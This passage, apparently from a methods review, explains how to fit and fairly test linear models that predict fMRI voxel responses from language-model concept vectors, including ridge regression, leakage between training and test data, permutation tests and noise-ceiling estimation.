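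The Natural Scenes Dataset is closer to everyday vision, but at least 90% of the pictures each participant saw contain two or more of COCO's 80 object categories, and people appear especially often. We can't obviously assign the response to a single concept, so caption vectors suit this dataset better than concept vectors do. The photographs in THINGS-fMRI fall between these extremes, with one named object in a natural setting.

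Researchers must also decide whether to use scanner time for new pictures or repeats. New pictures are better for a concept-level test. If participants in the invented example had seen one hammer 12 times, averaging would have reduced the measurement noise but not the effect of that hammer's peculiarities, and a perfect prediction of *m* would explain only about 9% of the variance instead of 39%. Repeats are better for studying individual scenes, because the model should also predict the differences between pictures. Allen and colleagues chose to show each picture three times because they expected the 7T scanner to give robust responses with so few showings. THINGS-fMRI shows most pictures once, so researchers need the 100 repeated ones to distinguish noise from real differences between photographs.

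Scanning more people also leaves less scanner time for each person. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes*, recorded responses to 57,120 images across 30 participants to better balance variety in people with variety in images. THINGS-fMRI has three participants, so it supports detailed models of individual brains but gives little information about how much people differ.

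| Dataset | People and scanner | Pictures per person | Showings of each picture | Time on screen | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS-fMRI | 3 people, 3T | 8,640 photographs of 720 concepts, plus 100 repeated photographs | 1, or 12 for the repeated photographs | 0.5 s | Spot unrecognisable objects |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 people, 7T | 9,209 to 10,000 scenes | Up to 3 | 3 s | Say whether the scene has appeared before |
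| Bonner and Epstein's isolated objects | 4 people, 3T | 810 objects from 81 categories | About 12 | 0.5 s | Spot warped objects |

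## Fitting the linear model and testing it on unseen concepts

With one vector for each of the 720 concepts and one averaged response per voxel and concept, the researchers can fit the weights.

### The model for one voxel

Xu and colleagues use the weighted sum introduced earlier, with an added error term:

$$y_{v,c} = \mathbf{h}_c \cdot \mathbf{w}_v + b_v + \varepsilon_{v,c}$$

Here **h** is the list of numbers in the vector, **w** is the list of weights, and *ε* is the remainder. The remainder includes measurement noise and any real difference between concepts that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers cannot reproduce.

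A hidden state in LLaMA3-70B contains 8,192 numbers, so each voxel needs 8,192 weights, and there are at most 720 responses to estimate them from. Many sets of weights match those responses perfectly. Suppose two of the 8,192 numbers are equal to each other for every concept in the fitting set, and weights of 1 and 1 match the responses. Weights of 1,001 and −999 match them just as well. But for a new concept with values of 1 and 1.1, the small weights give a prediction of 2.1, while the large ones give −97.9.

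Ridge regression, which Hebart and colleagues also used to separate overlapping responses, avoids such large weights by adding a penalty. It picks the weights and constant that minimise

$$\sum_{c} \left(y_{v,c} - \mathbf{h}_c \cdot \mathbf{w}_v - b_v\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_{v,i}^2$$

where *c* runs over the concepts in the fitting set and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The constant *b* usually carries no penalty, because shrinking it would pull the voxel's average response towards zero.

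As a toy case, take a vector with a single number, which is −1, 0 and 1 for three concepts, and a voxel that responds to them with −2, 0 and 2. With no penalty, the best weight is 2, which reproduces all three responses. With a penalty of 2, the quantity to minimise is

$$2(2 - w)^2 + 2w^2$$

A weight of 2 gives a total of 8, all of it from the penalty. A weight of 1 gives the lowest total, 4, half from the errors and half from the penalty. The model then predicts −1, 0 and 1, so in this case the penalty only makes the predictions less accurate. The penalty helps when the responses are noisy, because weights fitted without it also fit the noise, which will be different for new concepts.

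After subtracting the averages from the vectors and the responses, the solution for any number of features is

$$\mathbf{w}_v = \left(H^\top H + \lambda I\right)^{-1} H^\top \mathbf{y}_v$$

where each row of *H* is one concept's vector, **y** lists the voxel's responses and *I* is the identity matrix. For the toy case, this reduces to 4 / (2 + 2) = 1.

The penalty shrinks the solution more in directions where the concept vectors differ less. Along each of the main directions in which the vectors differ, ridge regression keeps a fraction *s*² / (*s*² + *λ*) of the unpenalised estimate, where *s*² measures how widely the concepts spread in that direction. In the toy case *s*² is 2, so the fraction is one half. With the same penalty, ridge regression would keep 99% of the estimate where *s*² is 200, but only 1% where it is 0.02. The predictions therefore depend mainly on large differences between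 the vectors.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT2-XL to predict brain responses to text and speech. They computed the model's vectors in three ways. With properly separated test data, ridge regression clearly outperformed unpenalised regression for all three.

Another way to write the ridge solution helps to explain how the test can go wrong. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, derive it for decoders. For an encoding model it becomes

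$$\hat{y}_{v,\text{new}} = \sum_{c} a_c\, y_{v,c}$$

with all responses measured from the voxel's average. The numbers *a* depend on the concept vectors and the penalty, but not on the brain data. The predicted response to "leopard" is thus a mixture of the measured responses to the concepts in the fitting set. If "cheetah" is among them and has a similar vector, its response will probably count for a lot.

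### Twenty rounds of fitting and testing

Xu and colleagues tested the model with 20-fold cross-validation, which works as follows.

1. Divide the 720 concepts into 20 batches of 36.
2. Set one batch aside, which leaves 684 concepts for fitting.
3. Choose the penalty using only the 684. Fit the model on some of them with each candidate penalty, predict the responses to the others, and keep the penalty that predicts best.
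4. Fit the weights again on all 684 concepts with the chosen penalty.
5. Predict the responses to the 36 concepts in the batch set aside.
6. Repeat with each of the other batches, so that every concept gets a prediction from a model fitted without it.

The concepts are unseen only by the linear model, which was fitted without any brain responses to them. Leopards appeared many times in LLaMA3-70B's training text, but this doesn't undermine the test because that text contained none of the participants' brain responses.

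The researchers then correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. Correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together across concepts, regardless of their average level and scale. In the toy case, predictions of −1, 0 and 1 correlate perfectly with responses of −2, 0 and 2, although two of the three predictions are wrong.

Explained variance, or R², counts these errors. Hadidi and colleagues define it for test data as

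$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y}_{\text{fit}})^2}$$

where the last term is the average response in the fitting set. A model that always predicts this average scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The toy predictions have squared errors that add up to 2, while always predicting the average gives 8, so R² is 0.75. If the weight were 5, the predictions would be −5, 0 and 5. The correlation would still be 1, but R² would fall to −1.25, which is worse than ignoring the vectors altogether.

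Xu and colleagues use correlation to decide which voxels the model predicts. They compare sets of features using noise-normalised R², because it can be read as a share of the variance. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, prefer R² for the same reason.

### Deciding which voxels the model predicts

Even meaningless predictions will correlate slightly with the measured responses by chance. These correlations typically differ from zero by about 0.17 with 36 concepts and about 0.04 with all 720.

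A permutation test shows what correlations chance alone can produce. In its simplest form, the researcher keeps the predictions, randomly reassigns the measured responses, and recalculates the correlation. The prediction for "hammer" might then be compared with the response to "lemon". Xu and colleagues used 10,000 permutations. The p-value is roughly the share of permutations that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

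If the vectors predicted activity in none of 100,000 voxels, about 1,000 would still pass a cutoff of p < 0.01 by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass, at 1%.

The usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, ranks the voxels from smallest to largest p-value. It finds the last rank *k* at which the p-value is no larger than 0.01 × *k* / 100,000, and accepts every voxel up to that rank. If 20,000 voxels pass, the cutoff is p = 0.002. At that cutoff, chance alone would produce at most about 200 false positives, or 1% of the 20,000.

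This is also why the test needs so many permutations. With only 100, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.01, so no voxel could pass unless nearly all voxels did.

A voxel can pass the significance test even when the prediction is very weak. With 720 concepts, the cutoff in this example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, which means the prediction explains roughly 1% of the variance in the averaged responses. A significant result in V1, for instance, does not by itself mean that the vectors explain much of what V1 does.

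The permutation test also cannot distinguish a sound prediction from one that depends on overlap between the fitting and test data. Shuffling breaks the link between predictions and responses in both cases, so both kinds of prediction will look better than chance.

### Photographs of one concept on both sides

Xu and colleagues averaged the photographs of each concept before dividing the data, so the same concept could not be in both the fitting set and the test set. If they had divided the photographs at random, most concepts would have been in both sets, and the model could have reproduced the typical response it had learned for each concept's vector, as it could in Güçlü and van Gerven's test.

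Random vectors would then appear to work. Suppose each concept gets 8,192 random numbers, and the researchers use six of its photographs for fitting and the other six for testing. With a weak penalty, the model can match the average response to the six fitting photographs for every concept. Take the invented voxel from the previous section, in which differences between concepts contribute a variance of 1, differences between photographs 9 and measurement noise 10. The averages over the two sets of six photographs would have a correlation of

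$$\frac{1}{1 + 19/6} \approx 0.24$$

The random vectors would therefore score about 0.24, far above chance. On concepts left out of the fitting, they would score about zero.

A researcher can check the test by replacing the language vectors with random ones, one per concept, and repeating the whole analysis. If the scores stay clearly above zero, the model can score well just because the test concepts were also in its training data. The researcher can fix this by putting all photographs of a concept in the same batch.

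Contier and colleagues divided the same THINGS recordings by scanning session, fitting on 11 sessions and testing on the twelfth. Every session contains a photograph of every concept, so all 720 concepts appeared in both the fitting and test data. The risk was smaller for them because they described each photograph with only 66 numbers, and random vectors of that length could match only about 9% of the variance between the 720 concepts' average responses. But their scores still measure how well a model predicts responses to new photographs of concepts it was fitted on, so they are not directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' scores.

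### Similar concepts on both sides

Even if no concept appears in both the fitting set and the test set, similar concepts can still be split between them, such as "leopard" and "cheetah". If the batches are random, a test concept's closest neighbour has a 95% chance of being in the fitting set.

This overlap is not an error in the same way, because if the two animals have similar vectors and evoke similar responses, the vectors have captured something true about the brain. But a model could do well while capturing only broad categories. Suppose that 40% of the variance in a voxel's averaged responses comes from differences between categories such as animals, food and vehicles. A model that predicted the category average for every concept would reach a correlation of 0.63 without predicting any differences between animals.

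To check for this, researchers can hold out a whole category, for example by fitting the model without any animals and then predicting the responses to all of them. Mitchell and colleagues did something similar with their 60 nouns, and accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. Removing a category also leaves less data for fitting, so a fair comparison is with a model fitted after removing the same number of concepts at random. Researchers can also subtract each category's average from both the predictions and the measured responses before correlating them, so that the correlation depends only on differences within categories.

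Shirakawa and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on this overlap. They re-examined two methods for reconstructing what a person saw from recordings in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Both methods predict CLIP features from brain activity and give them to an image generator. When they plotted the CLIP features of the captions, the scenes formed about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe most of these clusters. The training and test scenes overlapped considerably in these clusters.

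They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data. To predict the features of a skiing scene, for example, the decoder had to learn from scenes outside the skiing cluster. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the average of the scene's own cluster than to that of any other. Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster, often to 0%, while guessing would give 2.5%. The comparison condition used the same amount of training data but included the test scene's own cluster, so a smaller training set cannot explain the drop. The reconstructions were also much worse on another dataset, which had separate categories for training and testing.

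A common measure hid the failure. In pairwise identification, the prediction only has to be closer to the correct item than to one other item from the test set. Even without the relevant cluster, the decoders often beat chance on this measure. Shirakawa and colleagues explain how easily categories can inflate it. If the test set has *k* equally large categories, and a model guesses within categories but chooses correctly between them with probability *q*, its expected accuracy is

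$$\frac{1}{k} \times 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

A model that perfectly separates two categories and knows nothing else scores 75%. With 40 categories, it scores almost 99%.

These experiments concern decoders, but an encoding model tested on the same scenes, including one based on caption vectors, would also benefit from having been fitted to similar ones. Researchers still use the standard division of the dataset. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) fits on 8,859 scenes and tests on 982, and *Neurons++* (2026) tests on the 1,000 shared scenes.

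More varied training data should help the linear model generalise to new concepts. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and increased the number of clusters. The model never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. The 720 concepts in THINGS are much more varied than 40 clusters, which counts in favour of Xu and colleagues' test.

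The simulations also suggest caution in interpreting a failed category test. A fitting set without animals may contain little information about the directions in which animal vectors differ, so a failure to predict animals could come from that gap in the data. A model that does predict them provides strong evidence that the vectors' arrangement matters. The choice of regression also matters. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) shows mathematically why a decoder that assumes a sparse mapping, in which most weights are zero, can reconstruct unseen stimuli from few examples.

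### Preparing and tuning with the test data

Information can also leak from the test set into the fitting set before the regression begins. Researchers often rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they compute the mean and standard deviation from all 720 concepts, the test concepts affect the feature values used for fitting. Hadidi and colleagues avoid this by computing both from the fitting data and using the same values to rescale the test data. *Neurons++* describes the same precaution for the voxel responses.

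When Xu and colleagues compared the language vectors with shorter rivals, such as FastText's 300 numbers per word, they shortened the language vectors with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps only the leading ones. Equalising the lengths makes the comparison fairer, because longer vectors give the regression more predictors. *From Language to Cognition* (2025), a study of brain responses to language, reports that a model's size does not reliably predict its brain score once the number of features is controlled. However, long vectors do not fully explain such scores. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that previously reported similarities between language models and brain responses remained after dimension reduction.

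Applying SVD to all 720 vectors before dividing the concepts causes only a small leak, because SVD uses no brain responses. The leak is much larger when a preparation step does use the responses. Suppose a researcher picks the 100 features, out of 8,192, that correlate best with a voxel's responses across all 720 concepts before starting cross-validation. Even if the features were random numbers, the predictions for the held-out concepts would correlate at about 0.7 with the responses, because the held-out responses had already influenced which features the model uses.

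To detect such a leak, the researcher can first shuffle the brain responses among the concepts and then repeat every step, including feature selection. If the average score is not close to zero, some step has used the test responses. The researcher can fix this by repeating the preparation in each round, using only that round's 684 fitting concepts.

Tuning the penalty on the test data inflates the scores for the same reason as picking the layer that best predicts the brain. The tuned scores are higher than those from nested cross-validation, which chooses the penalty using a separate split of the fitting set, as Xu and colleagues did.

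The size of the gap varies. Hadidi and colleagues chose GPT2-XL's layer by its test score, to match an earlier study they were checking, and chose settings for their simple comparison models from the same number of options. When they made these choices on separate validation data instead, the results were nearly identical.

### What overlap did to language studies

The best measurements of the damage come from experiments where people read or listened to language. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset, and that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain responses. They divided the data at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to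 the text.

To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no information about words. Neighbouring sentences within a passage had similar numbers, and different passages had unrelated numbers. With random splits, these features predicted the fMRI responses better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

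When the researchers held out whole passages instead of splitting the data at random, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The middle layers did best, whereas the early and late layers had done best with random splits. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Overlap between training and test data can therefore raise the scores and change which model or layer appears to resemble the brain most.

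Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. They also tested simple features on properly separated data. These features were the position of a sentence or word, the number of words and, for the dataset in which they helped, GloVe vectors.

| Dataset | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that timing features account for, with random splits | Share that simple text features account for, with whole passages, sentences or stories held out |
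|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Sentences, electrodes on the brain | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

As the last column illustrates, splitting the data correctly does not show what a prediction depends on. On the passages, adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. In earlier work, an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights had also scored surprisingly well, and some researchers took this as a sign that its architecture is brain-like. Position and word count accounted for more than 98% of the variance the untrained model explained.

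The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores also weakened. Among models that take context into account, it was not significant in any of the three datasets when Hadidi and colleagues used proper splits and the best way of extracting each model's vectors.

In an earlier study, Kauf and colleagues argued for random splits because they let the fitting set cover a wider range of meanings. Hadidi and colleagues reply that the passage dataset has several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still fit the model on every topic. They also acknowledge that their timing features may capture some real linguistic information, because sentences in the same passage are usually about the same thing. The percentages in the table's middle column are therefore not pure measures of timing effects.

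Hadidi and colleagues do not dismiss the whole field. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other language datasets, only one used random splits. Studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues also note that noise and small samples may put large models at a disadvantage against simple features.

The timing problem should matter little for Xu and colleagues, because they averaged each concept's responses over 12 randomly ordered sessions. The nearest equivalent of sentence position in their data is a simple property of the objects, such as being alive or round, which can link the vectors to the brain responses even when the training and test sets share no concepts.

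## Estimating the noise ceiling and comparing participants

If the predictions for a voxel correlate at 0.35 with its measured responses, the vectors may miss most of what drives the voxel, or the measurements may be so noisy that no model could do much better. Researchers distinguish these cases by estimating a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on that voxel. They must also check whether a result from one brain holds in others.

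### The best possible score

A voxel's average response to a concept is the sum of *m*, its typical response to that concept, and an error due to the particular photographs shown and measurement noise. Let *σ<sub>m</sub>*² be the variance of *m* across concepts and *σ*² the variance of single responses around *m*. With *n* responses per concept, the variance of the averages across concepts is *σ<sub>m</sub>*² + *σ*²/*n*.

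A model that receives only a concept vector can at best predict *m* exactly. Its errors then have a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so the highest possible explained variance is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of this ratio. The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves it in a few steps. The error is unrelated to anything a model can compute from the concept, so the predictions covary with the averaged responses only as much as they covary with *m*. That covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of the predictions times the standard deviation of *m*. Dividing by the standard deviations of the predictions and the averaged responses gives

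$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

A model reaches this limit if it predicts *m*, or *m* multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

In a new invented voxel, differences between concepts contribute 0.2 to the response variance, differences between photographs of the same concept contribute 0.6, and measurement noise contributes 1.8. The person sees 12 photographs of each concept once each, as in THINGS-fMRI. Single responses vary around the concept's mean response *m* with a variance of 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, and averaging the 12 responses reduces this to 2.4 / 12 = 0.2. The ceiling is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5 in R², or 0.71 in correlation.

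The same voxel has other ceilings if the researcher predicts something other than concept averages.

| What the model predicts | Signal variance | Noise variance | Ceiling in R² | Ceiling in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response to one showing of one photograph | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| The average over 12 showings of one photograph | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| The average over 12 photographs of one concept | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

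The effect of the photograph counts as signal in the first two rows, because a model that receives the photograph could predict it, and as noise in the last row. Hebart and colleagues therefore estimated separate ceilings for single responses and for the photographs they had shown 12 times. With 12 showings, up to 80% of the variance in early visual cortex was explainable, but that figure does not apply to concept averages.

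Reaching the ceiling would also require the best possible mapping from concepts to responses. A linear model's weights have to be estimated from 684 noisy averages, so it would probably fall short of the ceiling even if the vectors contained all the relevant information. Some of the gap between score and ceiling is therefore probably due to errors in the weights rather than information missing from the vectors.

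### Two ways to estimate the ceiling

Researchers cannot observe *m* directly, so they estimate its variance from how much a voxel's responses differ between repeats. The across-trial variance method works as follows for the invented voxel.

1. For each concept, compute the variance of the 12 responses, dividing the summed squares by 11. Averaged over all the concepts, this gives about 2.4.
2. Compute the variance of the 720 averages, which is about 0.4.
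3. Subtract the noise that remains in the averages, 2.4 / 12 = 0.2. The other 0.2 is the estimated signal variance.
4. Divide the signal variance by the variance of the averages, which gives 0.5. Take the square root only if the score is a correlation.

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, estimate the signal and noise variances in this way from the three showings of each picture in their data. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* also uses three showings of each image and writes the ceiling as

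$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + 1/n}$$

where *q* is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise. This is the earlier formula with everything divided by the noise variance. It makes one fact easy to see: the ceiling is 50% when *q*² equals 1/*n*. For the invented voxel, *q*² is 0.2 / 2.4, or 1/12. The researchers left out images unless the participant had pressed a button on all three showings, since a missing response might mean that the person was not paying attention.

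Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, list common mistakes in these calculations. One is to divide by 12 instead of 11 in the first step, which underestimates the noise. For the invented voxel, this would raise the estimated ceiling from 0.50 to 0.54. The error is much larger with few repeats. With three photographs per concept, the true ceiling would be 0.20, but dividing by 3 instead of 2 would give 0.47. Another mistake is to leave in differences between the repeats' overall averages. If a voxel's signal is stronger throughout one session, that shift would inflate the noise estimate, so the researcher should first subtract each repeat's average.

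The second method uses split-half reliability. The researcher randomly divides each concept's 12 responses into two groups of six, averages each group, and correlates the two sets of averages across concepts. For the invented voxel, each half has a noise variance of 2.4 / 6 = 0.4, so the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{half}} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.4} \approx 0.33$$

This is too low for the full data, because each half contains twice as much noise as the average over all 12. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference:

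$$\frac{2\, r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}} = \frac{0.67}{1.33} = 0.5$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it has more questions. Here, a voxel's repeated responses correspond to the questions, and the concepts correspond to the people taking the test.

Different random splits give slightly different estimates, so researchers average over many. Maier and colleagues advise applying the Spearman-Brown correction to each split and averaging the results before taking the square root. The formula in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the square root of each result before averaging. This lowers the estimate somewhat, because the average of several numbers' square roots is never higher than the square root of the numbers' average. The post also warns that the method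 can work poorly when the two halves barely correlate. Its author's colleagues regularly used the method for recordings from neurons, with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each. THINGS-fMRI has more concepts than they had images, but only 12 photographs of each concept.

### Confusing correlation with explained variance

Suppose a model's predictions for the invented voxel correlate at 0.35 with the averaged responses. If the predictions have the right scale, R² is 0.35², or about 0.12. The same performance is therefore about 25% of the ceiling in R² (0.12 / 0.5) and about 50% of the ceiling in correlation (0.35 / 0.71).

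Dividing 0.35 by 0.5 to get 70% is wrong because 0.35 is a correlation and 0.5 is a ceiling on explained variance. Researchers can easily make this mistake with the split-half method, because they get the 0.5 by correlating two sets of responses and may take it for the highest possible correlation. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) reviewed the literature in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and found that most studies that use split-half ceilings make this mistake. The resulting ceilings are too low, so models can look closer to perfect than they are.

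Two halves of the data correlate less with each other than a perfect model would with either half, because both halves contain noise and the model contains none. Each half of the invented voxel's data correlates at about 0.58 with *m*, so a perfect model would also correlate at 0.58 with each half. The correlation between the halves is 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.33. Similarly, two complete experiments with 12 photographs per concept would correlate at 0.5, but a perfect model would correlate at 0.71 with either of them.

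The mistake can produce impossible results. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would seem to reach 120% of the ceiling when it actually reaches 85%.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing R² by a ceiling that they computed from signal and noise variance. Readers still need to check the units when they compare studies, because a model at 25% of the ceiling in one paper may be as good as a model at 50% in another.

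### Treating different photographs as repeats

Xu and colleagues estimated each voxel's ceiling from how much its responses varied across "repeated presentations of the same concept". Only 100 of the photographs appeared more than once, so this wording implies that different photographs of a hammer counted as repeats of "hammer". Differences between those photographs would then count as noise, as in the calculation for the invented voxel.

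Measuring the noise only from the 100 photographs that appeared in every session would instead give a noise variance of 1.8 / 12 = 0.15 in the averages. The remaining 0.25, including 0.05 from the particular photographs, would count as signal. The ceiling would be 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.63, and the model with a correlation of 0.35 would reach 20% of it instead of 25%.

Counting photographs as repeats is reasonable when testing concept vectors, because a concept vector contains nothing about the individual photograph. But a model can then reach the ceiling while leaving most of a voxel's response to pictures unexplained. In the invented voxel, pictures cause a variance of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and differences between concepts account for only 0.2 of that. A language model whose vectors predicted every *m* perfectly would reach 100% of the concept-level ceiling but explain only a quarter of the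 variance caused by pictures. The rest might depend on where the hammer lies, how the light falls on it or what is behind it.

Models that receive the photographs can exceed the concept-level ceiling. A vision model could compute features for each of the 12 photographs and predict the average of the 12 responses, including the part due to those particular photographs. For the invented voxel, a perfect vision model would reach an R² of 0.63, or 125% of the concept-level ceiling. Researchers who compare language vectors with vision models should therefore use a ceiling that applies to both, or compare the scores without dividing them by a ceiling.

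Dividing by the ceiling can also inflate chance results in noisy voxels. If a voxel's ceiling is 1%, an R² of 0.005, which could easily be due to chance, becomes 50% of the ceiling. Xu and colleagues therefore compared sets of features only in voxels with a ceiling above 5%, so that the division multiplies a score by at most 20. A 5% ceiling is still low. With 12 photographs per concept, it means that the variance due to differences between concepts is less than 0.5% of the variance among responses to the same concept.

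The estimated ceiling is uncertain by roughly this amount. With 720 concepts and 12 independent responses to each, the estimate for a voxel with no concept signal would typically differ from zero by about 5 percentage points, and about one such voxel in six would pass the cut-off by chance. The cut-off alone is therefore a weak filter, but the maps also leave out voxels that fail the significance test. A voxel can also be missing from a map because its measurements were poor, so a blank patch of cortex is not evidence that language vectors fail to predict activity there.

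### When the estimates are wrong

The calculations so far assume that a voxel responds in the same way each time and that only the noise changes. Maier and colleagues examined what happens when this is false. In their model, the responses of one voxel to all the stimuli in repeat *ℓ* are

$$\mathbf{v}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_k w_k^{(\ell)} \boldsymbol{\phi}_k + \boldsymbol{\eta}^{(\ell)}$$

Each *φ* is a pattern of responses across the stimuli, for example high for animals and low for tools. The weight *w* is how strongly the voxel expresses that pattern in this repeat, *b* is a constant and *η* is noise.

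If the weights are the same in every repeat, the across-trial variance method is correct apart from errors that shrink as the number of stimuli grows. The split-half method is correct too, provided that the number of repeats is even and all repeats are equally noisy. If the weights change, both methods count the change as noise and their estimates are too low. In R² units, the across-trial variance method gives

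$$\text{estimated ceiling} = \text{true ceiling} - \frac{V}{nT}$$

where *V* is the variance between repeats in the noise-free response and *T* is the variance of the averaged responses. The shortfall gets smaller as researchers add repeats.

The weights could change because the person is more alert on some days, or because the response to a photograph changes as it becomes familiar. Before the last session of THINGS-fMRI, participants had seen each of the 100 repeated photographs 11 times.

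The formula also applies when different photographs count as repeats. The invented voxel has a *V* of 0.6 from the photographs and a *T* of 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.6 / (12 × 0.4) = 0.125. This is the difference between the ceiling for a model that receives the photographs (0.625) and the ceiling for a concept vector (0.5).

Maier and colleagues tested their analysis on how 1,049 voxels in the first participant's V1 responded to the 100 repeated photographs in THINGS-fMRI. They estimated the ceilings from different numbers of repeats, up to all 12, averaging over 50 random selections for each number. They then ran the same procedure on simulated voxels with constant weights, for which they knew the true ceiling.

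In the real data, the two methods gave nearly the same answers. In the simulation, both matched the true ceiling except when it was low and there were few repeats, in which case they overestimated it. This happens because the estimated signal variance is sometimes negative by chance, and researchers replace negative values with zero but keep the values that are too high by chance, which raises the average.

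The simulated curves resembled the real ones, but the true ceiling in V1 can't be inferred from that resemblance. Maier and colleagues point out that simulations with different true ceilings can produce the same curves, and that the real ceiling could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1, depending on how much the weights change. The test covered one region in one person and used repeats of the same photograph, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' concept-level ceilings.

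When the estimated ceiling may be too low, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. The lower end is the raw score, which would be the right share if the true ceiling were 1. The upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the invented voxel, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.25 in R², or from 0.35 to 0.50 in correlation. A map of only the divided scores therefore shows the upper ends of these intervals.

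Noise shared between repeats has the opposite effect. If slow scanner drift raises the responses to the same pictures in two repeats, the estimators include the drift in the signal and set the ceiling too high. This is less of a problem for concept averages in THINGS-fMRI, which combine 12 sessions.

### Separate maps or a group average

Xu and colleagues fitted and tested their model separately for each of the three people and made three maps. The second and third maps are replications of the first, and the informative voxels lay in similar places in all three. Each map supports the claim that if that person saw more everyday objects of the same kind, the vectors would again predict the responses of these voxels better than chance.

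In *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects*, Watson and Andrews (2024) used the same recordings but averaged the responses over the three people. Before doing so, they aligned the brains to a template, smoothed the responses over 4 mm, and averaged them over each concept's 12 photographs. They then fitted a single model to 480 concepts, using the 66 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices, and tested it on the other 240.

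Averaging over people reduces measurement noise. If all three people had the invented voxel in the same place, with the same responses to each photograph, the variance from measurement noise would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and the ceiling would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. The variance of 0.05 from the photographs would remain, because all three people saw the same ones, so even an unlimited number of participants would raise the ceiling only to 0.80.

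The group map hides disagreement between participants. A strong effect in one person and none in the other two can produce the same average as a moderate effect in all three. If two people's face areas are a centimetre apart, averaging can also blur both. Watson and Andrews assessed significance by shuffling the concepts, so a significant result means that the model would probably work for other concepts in this three-person average, but the test doesn't show whether it would work in other people.

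Doerig and colleagues did test across people. They fitted a separate caption model for each of the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset and computed its correlation with the responses to 515 test scenes. At each location in the brain, they then used a *t*-test to check whether the average of the eight correlations differed from zero. The test compares the average with how much the people differ:

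$$t = \frac{\text{average correlation}}{\text{standard deviation across people}\,/\sqrt{N}}$$

If the correlations at some location have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 across eight people, *t* is 3.5 and the p-value is just under 0.01. With three people and the same mean and standard deviation, *t* is 2.2 and the p-value is 0.16. A *t*-test across three people can therefore miss an effect that is clear in each of them, which is a good reason to analyse them separately.

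A significant *t*-test supports a claim about the average of the population the eight participants came from. It does not show that everyone has the effect, because the average can be above zero even if some people have a correlation of zero. The population is also narrower than people in general, because Allen and colleagues chose the eight for the quality of their data.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

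Doerig and colleagues also compared their model with predictions based on other people's brain responses. For each voxel, they correlated one person's responses to the test scenes with the average responses of the other seven, and then averaged the correlations over all eight people. In every region they examined, the model used scene captions to predict a person's responses about as well as the other seven people's average did.

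Agreement between people is not a strict upper bound on the model's score, and in some voxels the model scored higher. Doerig and colleagues explain that a model fitted to one person can capture stable features of that person's responses that the others do not share.

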